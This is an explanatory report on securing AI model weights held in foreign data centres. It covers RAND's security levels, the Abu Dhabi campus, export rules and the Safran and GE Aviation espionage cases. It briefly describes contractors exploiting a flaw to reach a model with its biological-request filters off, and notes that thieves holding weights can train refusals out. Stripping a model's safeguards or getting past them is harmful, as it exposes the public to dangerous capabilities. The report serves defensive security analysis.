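# Insider threat lessons for securing AI model weights held abroad

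## What model weights are and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run the model. AI developers increasingly keep copies in data centres abroad, where another company's staff may run the machines and another government makes the law. The weights are a developer's most valuable file, and past thefts of industrial secrets may help show how safe they are in another country. The best-documented thefts were from jet-engine makers and chipmakers. A few were from AI companies, though the insiders there took something other than weights.

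### What a thief would gain

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, is a web of simple connected units, and a weight is the strength of the connection between two units. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights as the network works through examples. The finished weights largely determine how the model responds to any input. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, fill terabytes of storage.

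The weights are easy to confuse with the training data, code and algorithmic insights used to make them. Training data is the text, images and other material from which the model learned. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which supplied most of the vocabulary in this field, notes that developers often scrape this material from public sources or buy it from brokers, so they have less exclusive control over it. Code is the software that trains and runs the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how behind the model, and they are the hardest of the three to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel, describes insights that exist in code, documents and researchers' heads at once. Some are so compact that an overheard phone call could reveal them.

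A thief who steals model weights can run or adapt the model immediately, without doing any research, but has only one model, which will become outdated. A stolen algorithmic insight gives the thief nothing to run at first, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are in this respect worth more than any single model. The distinction matters for reading the industrial cases because much of what people stole from engine makers and chipmakers was know-how, which is more like an algorithmic insight than a weights file.

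Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the large cost of developing the model. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to RAND, the thief would still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network. RAND estimated the computing cost in 2024 at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them.

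A thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals out. Other safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers that screen requests and answers, and these are not part of the stolen file. Bengio and colleagues observe that a thief also would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push a company to release its models carefully.

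In April 2026 the American company Anthropic judged the hacking abilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview too strong for general release and confined it to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software. This programme, Project Glasswing, works only as long as Anthropic controls who can run the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on laboratory security written after the launch, argues that the theft of a model at this level could have severe consequences, including faster and more capable cyberattacks. It describes models kept inside the company as a greater concern, since these include versions without safeguards and versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. A data centre may therefore hold weights more dangerous than those of any product on sale.

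### Insiders and states

An insider is someone whose job gives them authorised access to premises, systems or information. A state actor is a government body or someone working at its direction. An engineer who copies files for an intelligence service is both. A company that steals for its own profit is not a state actor under this definition, even if its government welcomes the theft.

When weights are held abroad, it helps to distinguish insiders by who employs them and who can give them orders. The most obvious insiders are the developer's own staff, both the researchers who work with the weights and the engineers who run the systems that store them. The developer hires these people, can vet them and can monitor what they do on its network.

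A developer has much less say over the data-centre operator's staff than over its own. Developers rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, whose technicians and administrators work close to the machines that hold the developers' weights. People disagree about how far a developer's security promises cover threats from these workers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rulebook for dangerous models, promised to protect weights against corporate espionage teams. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that this must include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all supply Anthropic with computing power.

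Contractors are the third group, and the clearest recent incident involved one of them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 to describe what appears to be the same episode. A few contractors at data-labelling firms, whose workers prepare and grade training examples, exploited a flaw to obtain a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights. Anthropic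 could cut off the contractors because they were using the model on its servers, but a stolen copy of the weights would have kept working.

The last group is people acting under compulsion from the host state, meaning the country where the data centre stands. They may work for any employer. A technician who would never take a bribe may still obey a court order or a demand from the security service, and may have no legal right to tell the developer. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy weights in secret from outside. RAND warns that developers based in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil will have a significantly harder time than the analysis implies. RAND was writing about a developer's home country, but the reasoning also applies to a rented data hall abroad, where the host government can reach the building, the staff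 and the network cables without crossing a border.

Security policies treat these groups differently, sometimes in ways that matter a great deal for sites abroad. In the version of its policy quoted in the essay on its commitments, Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk" but treated "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" as out of scope for its ASL-3 standard. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's own label and does not correspond exactly to RAND's SL3, described below.) The 2026 version goes further. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it calls for protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive. The commentary also notes that the policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks everyone should have to do, and doubts that Anthropic's own measures will come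 to match those it recommends for everyone.

### RAND's two scales

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and drew up two matching scales for comparing attackers with defences. Operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) grades an attacker by the people, time and money available for a single operation. Security level (SL1 to SL5) grades a system by the strongest attacker it could be expected to stop. The right-hand column gives a few examples from RAND's much longer lists of measures.

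| Level | Attacker (OC) | Defence (SL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs: one person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely to stop amateurs; ordinary access controls and basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely to stop most of them; weights only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with fewer resources but real access | Likely to stop both; fewer people with access, joint approval for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme |
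| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | Likely to stop most of them; hardware that shields weights during use, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly stop most of them; weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

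RAND puts insiders at level 3 because stopping a disgruntled employee costs about as much as stopping a criminal gang. But an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is part of an operation that may also have hackers, money and legal cover, and that operation belongs at OC4 or OC5. An insider programme that meets SL3 could therefore work as designed and still fail to stop a recruited technician.

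RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while they reserve OC5 operations for their few highest priorities. A government could therefore assign a hundred specialists to stealing AI weights even if the weights were not its first priority.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their judgements about the top of the scale differed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adopts almost the same description of the top attacker as RAND, and extends protection beyond the weights to research, software and the data that flows in and out of a model. *AI Security Priorities*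 (2026), a research agenda from July, still ranks securing weights against the strongest adversaries among the hardest problems in the field.

No public audit shows how secure the frontier laboratories are, so the available assessments are informed opinion. In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry group preparing for SL5, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some far behind, but stressed that this was a personal estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which is undated but discusses events of April 2026, placed frontier companies broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with some measures that meet or approach SL4, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that some developers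 had committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security among the areas where the company must "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness.

If these estimates are right, the companies could probably stop a thief acting alone but probably not a determined state. The estimates apply to each company as a whole, so they don't show how secure a particular building in a particular country is.

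### The public record

Bengio and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of model weight theft. That still appears to be true in early December 2026.

Some leaks come close to theft. RAND cited press reports that a Meta model leaked in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and judged that at least one of them was among the best at the time. Nobody could recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues treat leakage and theft as separate routes, which is presumably why these cases do not contradict their finding, though the owner's loss of control is much the same. The cases are less useful for studying espionage, because a public leak reveals little about how an intelligence service would obtain a model's weights and keep that secret.

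Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in an advisory about it. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American frontier models since 2024. The alleged extraction is good evidence that rivals want these models' abilities, but it provides no evidence that anyone has taken a weights file.

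The lack of a confirmed theft is only slightly reassuring. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and intruders of this class usually go undetected for years. Copying weights also leaves the originals in place, so a developer could have its weights stolen and notice nothing missing. But the lack of a confirmed theft is not evidence of hidden ones, since outsiders would see the same thing if no thefts had happened.

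There is no known theft of model weights against which to test a vetting rule or an encrypted chip. Engine makers and chipmakers, however, have had technology stolen, sometimes at sites abroad and sometimes with a foreign government involved. In the best-documented cases, the public record shows who had access, who approached them and how the material left the building.

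## Where American AI models are hosted abroad and who has access

How far those cases apply to AI depends on who would own, run and staff the data centres that hold the weights. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). But American companies are looking for space in South-East Asia and the Gulf, and one of the largest projects outside the United States is in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

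### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus in May 2025. Fast Company Middle East reported that it would cover 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi and have five gigawatts of capacity, which one RAND analyst estimated was enough for 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips.

According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 builds the campus and American companies operate the data centres. Only the big American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers may use the computing power. They can sell services from there to customers within 3,200 kilometres, an area with nearly half the world's population.

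The split between an Emirati builder and American operators is not clear-cut. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 also has computing power of its own. The UAE Embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, on clusters in the UAE "used and owned by G42". None of this suggests that G42 has misused its position, but a developer that worries about state actors can hardly treat it as an ordinary landlord.

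The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. Oracle is working on it with G42, and OpenAI, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also involved. In September 2026 Reuters reported that the first 200 megawatts were due to start running before the end of the year. On 17 November IT Business Net's newswire article *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described them as "supposed to be live this year". The UAE Embassy gives a higher figure of 500 megawatts in 2026. The ambassador confirmed in May that the first Nvidia chips had arrived. None of these accounts describes a working data centre, so in late 2026 the first phase was probably close to opening but not yet in service. The full campus is much further off. At full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test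 yet*, 2026).

War has already changed the plan for Stargate UAE. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters's sources expected the first phase to go ahead with extra protection and the rest to become a network of sites across the country, some perhaps underground. G42 said that work was progressing as planned. Using several sites makes sense as protection against missiles, but each extra site needs its own guards and technicians, which means more insiders. The war may also make skilled staff harder to find, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out, and an operator short of engineers cannot be as selective about whom it lets in.

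### What the agreements and licences require

The published terms are mostly about chips. American officials worried most that advanced chips sold to the UAE would be diverted to China or do work for Chinese companies. The Commerce Department promised measures against diversion and stricter checks on customers' identities. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would deal with the problem, because AI hardware is too bulky to smuggle in a briefcase. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said only operators and cloud providers approved by the US government could run the data centers (The National, 2025).

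Model weights take up a few terabytes and fit on drives that can be carried in a briefcase, so Sacks's reasonable point about the difficulty of smuggling server racks doesn't apply to them. Vetting customers also does little to stop a technician from copying the file.

G42 has made two commitments that go beyond customer checks. In 2024 it reached an agreement with Microsoft, in consultation with both governments, that sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. G42 is also testing a system that uses cryptography to track every job on its AI clusters, so that American officials can see in real time who is using the chips. Helberg called this commitment voluntary. The system could expose a forbidden customer renting time on the cluster, but its stated purpose does not include detecting someone copying weights from storage. The Embassy's summary of the Microsoft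 agreement does not specify how either company must vet staff.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, relaxed the licensing rules for the UAE. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries can too, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and Google but not Anthropic. G42 and a related company, Core42, can also do so until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or BIS's approval.

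The rule governs who may receive chips but sets no standard for storing model weights or screening the people who work near them. Its only provision on staff makes access easier. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, but the rule lets approved organisations share a range of sensitive goods and technology with UAE nationals without a licence, on certain conditions. The chips that arrived by May came before the rule, presumably under individual licences. The Commerce Department does not normally publish the terms of such licences, so they may include stricter conditions on staff.

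Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. Reuters didn't specify whether the agreement covers subcontractors, Chinese-made equipment in the buildings or individual employees, which are the points that would matter most to someone guarding weights.

Saudi Arabia is following a similar path with a less developed framework. Its state-backed company Humain plans more than six gigawatts of capacity and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). The Saudi deal of May 2025 consisted of over $80 billion in agreements between companies, as CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) recounts, whereas the UAE signed a framework between governments. The July 2026 rule covers only the UAE, but in both countries a company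 backed by the host state is building the data centres.

### Serving a model and training a new one

AI developers can use a data centre for training, which means producing a new model or improving an old one, or for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Companies have a reason to run inference close to their customers, because the answers arrive sooner. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power and chips, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

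Data centres hold model weights whether they train models or only serve them. Servers must load the model to answer requests, so a data centre that only serves a model still holds a complete copy of it. A training centre holds weights saved at intervals during training, along with the code and often the training data. These weights may belong to a model that the developer has not released. To keep weights out of a country altogether, a developer has to handle local users' requests on servers elsewhere, which makes responses somewhat slower.

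Brookings adds a third case, running models for research, which falls between training and inference. This is technically inference, but researchers may be testing unreleased models with new techniques, so an observer could learn much of what they would learn from watching training. A contract that allowed "inference only" at a foreign site would therefore need to specify who may run inference and on which models.

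Public statements about the Abu Dhabi site mostly describe serving models, not training them. The Commerce Department spoke of fast services for the region, and Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. If Ellison's description is right, the site will hold current frontier weights. The Commerce Department's announcement does not rule out training, and the site would probably be big enough for it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100-megawatt data centre as large but no longer on the scale of frontier training, and Stargate UAE would be ten times that size.

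### Neighbours and contractors

The Abu Dhabi campus has a short list of approved users, but many other data centres will rent to almost anyone. In colocation, several companies rent space in one building for their own servers and share its power, cooling and network connections. According to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity.

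Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman worry that an American company's servers may stand inches from a Chinese company's. The machines need constant replacement, and short-term local contractors often do the work. A tenant or technician who is regularly in the building could get past the key cards and cameras, hide surveillance equipment, or swap in altered parts. Flaws in the software that separates tenants also sometimes let one see into another's environment.

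The contractor seems a more general problem than the Chinese neighbour. A developer can avoid the neighbour by choosing another building, but every data centre needs maintenance, including those in Abu Dhabi that house approved tenants. The contractor may also work for a maintenance firm that the developer has never dealt with, so the developer's own vetting rules may not cover whoever repairs the servers.

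The essay's figures suggest a limit to its argument. If more than 90 per cent of public data centres hold only a fifth of computing capacity, the biggest clusters must mostly be in buildings that a single company controls. A large training run can fill whole buildings, so it seems unlikely that an American company would train its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant, as Shah and Feldman imagine. A finished model serving customers in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur is more likely to be in shared space. Shah and Feldman cite no case in which anyone used shared space to take weights.

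A company that wants to avoid sharing a data centre may still have little choice. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions on data centres across South-East Asia while American firms compete for room in the same markets. Vacancies have been near zero for three years, and landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are. Shah and Feldman want American regulators to set minimum standards for entry, staff screening and equipment checks, but they accept that these would not bind a landlord in Malaysia. For sites overseas, they recommend that companies handling frontier AI at least find out who the other tenants are.

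### What a host government can demand

A host government may not need to recruit a spy if it can order the company that runs the site to disclose data or change how it operates. Such an order is less useful if the hardware prevents even that company from reading the weights. Brookings warns that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence systems, which do not always align with American interests.

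Britain is one such ally. With a judicial commissioner's approval, a minister can use the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to order a telecommunications operator to maintain the technical means of giving the authorities access to data. The operator generally may not reveal the order, so a developer using that operator might never learn of it. Parliament wrote the Act with communications in mind, and it is unclear how far it would apply to model weights stored in a rented data hall.

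China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is more sweeping. FDD's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a think tank's comment to the Commerce Department, explains that the law obliges private companies under Chinese jurisdiction to cooperate with the authorities. This can matter even if an American developer keeps its weights outside China. Shah and Feldman's Chinese tenant rents space in another country but is still bound by Beijing's intelligence laws. The data centre's landlord and the local government may not know what Beijing has asked of that tenant.

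In Abu Dhabi, ownership may matter more than any statute. The Emirati government has little need for a court order when making requests of a company that its national security adviser controls. The promise that American companies will operate the data centres is therefore an important safeguard, if it also covers who can enter the server halls and administer the machines. Some risk would remain, because an American company's local employees are still subject to Emirati law.

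### The January 2025 rule on storing weights

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a short-lived rule aimed at much of this, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the rule extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions, and created a new export control on model weights, listed under the code 4E091. The control applied to certain advanced models with both civilian and military uses, and only if the developer had not published their weights.

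The rule restricted where and how companies could store such weights. According to Shah and Feldman, one safeguard required weights to be kept on separate servers from other companies' data. That would have addressed some of the digital risks of colocation, but not the risk from a contractor with access to the server that holds them. Data-centre operators could also apply for validated end-user status, a standing approval that meant they did not need a licence for each shipment of chips. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* noted that in return they had to meet baseline security obligations from 15 January 2026.

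FDD urged the Commerce Department to extend these obligations by applying the cybersecurity standards to systems around the data centre as well, including those that outside contractors use, because Chinese hackers had targeted such systems. FDD dated its comment 15 May 2025, the day companies were to start complying with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the department had announced that it would rescind the rule, and the under secretary in charge had told officials not to enforce it. The security obligations for data centres, due in January 2026, never came into force.

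Formal repeal came a year and a half later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is chiefly about Chinese companies' use of American chips. Overseas data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips to supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American developers can therefore keep expanding in the markets that worry Shah and Feldman.

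The new rule may reduce the number of Chinese customers at some data centres, but it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents floor space for its own servers without using anyone's American chips. With the 2025 rule gone, no American export rule appears to be written specifically for closed weights. Protecting them abroad now depends mainly on the developers' own security policies and their contracts with operators.

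### The arguments for and against building abroad

Supporters of building data centres abroad first point to the shortage of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the economics of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that how quickly it could start running mattered more than power prices, taxes or tariffs. A one-year delay in the United States would reduce the centre's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion by about $550 million. Typical projects took about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

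Those numbers only weakly support building in the Gulf. The UAE's advantage over the United States is two months, and the baseline leaves out the war with Iran. When the model includes a six-month delay and higher shipping and insurance costs, returns in the UAE fall slightly below those in the United States. Total capacity is a stronger argument for the Gulf, because American grids and local opposition to new data centres may limit how much companies can build at home, no matter how long they take.

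CNAS, a Washington think tank, also argues on strategic grounds that the United States should supply computing power to partner countries before China can, to keep them dependent on American technology. If the United States refuses, Gulf states might turn to other suppliers, since they have the money and energy to build anyway. However, CNAS would require security safeguards in the Gulf and keep frontier model training in the United States and its closest allies.

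Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned in May 2025 that the UAE deal "could undermine building the AI future in America". Brookings is more concerned that a single foreign facility may concentrate chips, weights and training data that spies, saboteurs or insiders would want, under another country's laws and within range of its enemies' drones. It also fears that the host state will gradually gain leverage as American companies come to depend on it. OpenAI's ties to Abu Dhabi suggest how this could happen. The company has signed agreements with the emirate's government, energy companies and sovereign investors, and Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A company with such ties might be reluctant to accuse its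 host of spying.

Brookings nonetheless does not oppose foreign data centres. It thinks the choice of which assets and workloads to place in each country, and on what conditions, depends on the host's laws and alignment with the United States, whether an American or a foreign company runs the site, and what the computers are used for. The August 2026 paper only sets out the problem, and Brookings planned to publish its detailed comparisons over the following nine months.

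One possible answer is CNAS's proposal to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, such as Britain and Australia. This would keep unreleased models and much of the know-how behind them out of the Gulf. It would protect finished models less, because serving a model abroad means storing its weights there. A developer could also decide where to serve each model, using riskier sites for older or weaker ones and keeping the most dangerous in the United States. Emirati customers would then have to send some requests overseas, which is hard to reconcile with Ellison's promise of the most advanced models for every government agency.

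## Jet engines: recruited staff in Suzhou and the approach to GE Aviation

The French engine maker Safran and GE Aviation, part of the American company General Electric, have a joint venture that supplies engines for airliners. Between 2013 and 2018, officers from the Jiangsu province branch of China's intelligence and security agency, the Ministry of State Security, tried to steal secrets from both companies. Safran had an office in Suzhou, a city in Jiangsu, so the officers could meet its employees at a local restaurant. The GE engineer they wanted worked in Cincinnati, so they had to bring him to China or travel to meet him. That distance probably helps explain why the approach to GE led to an arrest, while the people accused of helping in Suzhou have avoided arrest.

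Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch, worked on both operations. Investigators later found his messages, pay stubs and recordings of his meetings in an iCloud account that backed up his iPhone. Much of the public record therefore comes from the officers' own words.

According to The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China's Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023), the hacking of aviation companies began in 2010. A state-owned Chinese manufacturer had just chosen the GE and Safran venture to supply the engine for the C919, China's first home-built commercial airliner. American prosecutors say a Chinese state-owned company was also trying to develop a comparable engine. If they are right, China was buying the engine and trying to steal it at the same time, so having China as a customer did not protect Safran and GE.

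### The Suzhou office

Most of the detail about Suzhou comes from an indictment filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018). It charged two officers of the Jiangsu branch, six hackers and two Chinese employees of the Suzhou office. The employees were Tian Xi, a product manager, and Gu Gen, who managed the office's IT infrastructure and security. Neither has stood trial, and both are presumed innocent.

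Prosecutors allege that an intelligence officer met Tian at a Suzhou restaurant in mid-November 2013. On 27 November the officer offered to bring Tian malware, meaning software for breaking into a computer, that evening. He suggested that Tian take "the Frenchmen" out to dinner, where the officer would pretend to bump into them. In December he asked Tian three times whether the malware was in place. On 25 January 2014 Tian allegedly installed it on a company laptop from a USB drive and texted the officer, "The horse was planted this morning," referring to a Trojan horse, a type of malware. The indictment does not name the officer, but The New York Times reported that the messages with Tian were in Xu's iCloud account.

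The laptop's user was Frederic Hascoet, a Safran project manager visiting from France to oversee a joint venture that assembled engine parts. He told the jury at Xu's trial that his computer was infected during the visit, according to WCPO's *Prosecutors tie alleged spymaster Yangun Xu to malware attack*. The officers' ultimate goal was to get into Safran's network in France, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*. Presumably they expected Hascoet to take the laptop home and connect it there. This approach could work even if the Suzhou office held no valuable engine designs, as long as staff from headquarters visited regularly.

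Two Justice Department press releases give different dates for the malware. *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, from October 2018, gives 25 January 2014, while the November 2022 release on Xu's sentence places it in 2013. Most likely, Xu gave the instruction in 2013 and Tian carried it out in January 2014, which is the order of events in the indictment.

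Gu's alleged role is more troubling for anyone protecting a site abroad. On 17 January 2014, the officer met Gu at the same restaurant. Gu mentioned that Safran was warning staff about a fake email that claimed to come from top management. The officer asked a colleague, Chai Meng, whether Chai's team had sent it. Chai said it had, and the officer told Gu. If this account is right, the person responsible for the site's security knew who was attacking the company more than a week before the malware was installed.

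Safran learned of the malware from outside its Suzhou office. On 19 February a company computer sent a signal to an internet address that the hackers controlled, and American law enforcement alerted French officials. A week later Safran asked Gu to check its records for that address. Gu allegedly warned the officer the same day, and within hours a member of the hackers' group had deleted the address to hide the connection.

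The company had good reason to ask Gu, since checking such records was part of the job, but by asking, it told the suspected spies which of their addresses investigators had found. Gu could help them without access to any engine drawings, because a security manager knows what the company has noticed and what it plans to do next. A developer with weights in a foreign data centre would face the same problem if it relied on the site's own security staff to investigate a suspected theft, since one of them might have been recruited.

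It is unclear how much the hackers gained from Suzhou. The indictment describes the infected laptop, but it does not identify any files taken from Safran or allege that anyone used the laptop to reach the network in France. It does allege that in September 2014, seven months after the discovery, the hackers used a web page on one of Safran's domains to infect a computer at an Oregon company that made parts for the engine. They then stole commercial data from the company until May 2015, when it found and removed the malware. Prosecutors have not explained whether the hackers' use of Safran's domain was connected to Tian's laptop. The case is therefore good evidence that an intelligence service saw a small office as a way into headquarters, but weak evidence that the plan worked.

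### The paid talk in Nanjing

Xu's approach to GE Aviation began in March 2017, when an official at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics messaged one of the company's engineers on LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk. The engineer worked on the light carbon-composite parts of jet engines, including the cases that surround the fan blades. He had grown up in a Chinese village and moved to the United States for graduate study. He told The New York Times that he felt honoured by the invitation. The trip would also let him attend a nephew's wedding and a college reunion.

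The engineer did not ask GE for permission because he knew it would refuse. He told his hosts that he could not discuss GE's proprietary work. But according to the federal appeals court's opinion in the case, *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), he downloaded five GE training documents to his own computer without authorisation before leaving. The documents were export-controlled, so sending them abroad required a licence. He said he wanted them to help prepare his slides.

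In Nanjing the university official introduced the engineer to Xu, who called himself "Qu Hui" and was posing as an officer of a provincial science association. A student at his talk asked about the structure of a material on one of the slides, and the engineer declined to answer because the information belonged to GE. Afterwards the official gave the engineer $3,500 in cash for his travel and the talk. Back in the United States, the engineer realised that he had left the presentation, which included pictures with GE's logo, on a university computer. He emailed a student to ask for the file to be deleted.

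Xu had used paid talks like this since 2013. Davis describes a routine in which specialists from Chinese state aviation companies or the university told Xu what technology they wanted, met the visitor and then assessed what they had obtained. Xu and his colleagues also hacked or copied some visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while other officers took the visitors to dinner, so a visitor who refused every improper question could still have data stolen from a laptop.

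In a recorded meeting, Xu explained to Chinese engineers why he needed patience. Experts working abroad faced such tight company security, he said, that it would be "very difficult for them to directly take large batches of materials". The remark suggests that limits on copying hinder spies, since Xu planned around them. It is harder to know how far such limits would protect model weights, because stealing weights means removing one very large file, while an engine expert can pass on useful answers one at a time.

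Xu used different methods on the other people he approached. A Honeywell engineer in Phoenix accepted $5,000 and a flight to Nanjing, and later pleaded guilty to exporting controlled information without a licence. An engineer at the aviation company Fokker agreed to visit after Xu arranged help for the engineer's parents, who had lost their home in China to a development project. An IT specialist at Boeing broke off contact when he realised that Xu was not interested in his expertise.

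Xu generally looked for people with ties to China. The Times cautions that China's recruiting has already exposed innocent employees of Chinese origin to unfair suspicion, and treating such ties as a warning sign could add to that suspicion. It would also be useless in a Suzhou office, where most local staff would presumably have such ties.

### How the FBI took over

The FBI began investigating the engineer's trip but has never disclosed how it learned about the trip. On 1 November 2017 GE's IT staff collected the removable disks and laptops of everyone in his group, calling it a security review. GE's security officers and two FBI agents then questioned him. He claimed at first that he had only visited friends and family, then gradually admitted the rest. The agents offered not to recommend charges if he helped them, and he agreed. GE put him on unpaid leave and dismissed him several months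 later.

From then on the FBI controlled the correspondence. Agents and linguists guided the engineer, but he wrote the messages himself so that they would sound authentic. In January 2018 he told Xu that he had heard rumours of layoffs and was collecting as much information as he could. Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. GE altered a two-page document so that it contained nothing valuable, and the engineer sent it with a warning that it was proprietary. Xu replied with a list of "domestic requirements", including questions about the software used to design composite structures.

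In February Xu asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. GE removed anything sensitive from the list before the engineer sent it. Xu called the contents "pretty good stuff" and asked the engineer to bring the files to a meeting in Europe. In under a year, Xu had gone from requesting a general academic talk to requesting the contents of a company computer. At Xu's trial James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, described this as typical of how intelligence officers recruit a source.

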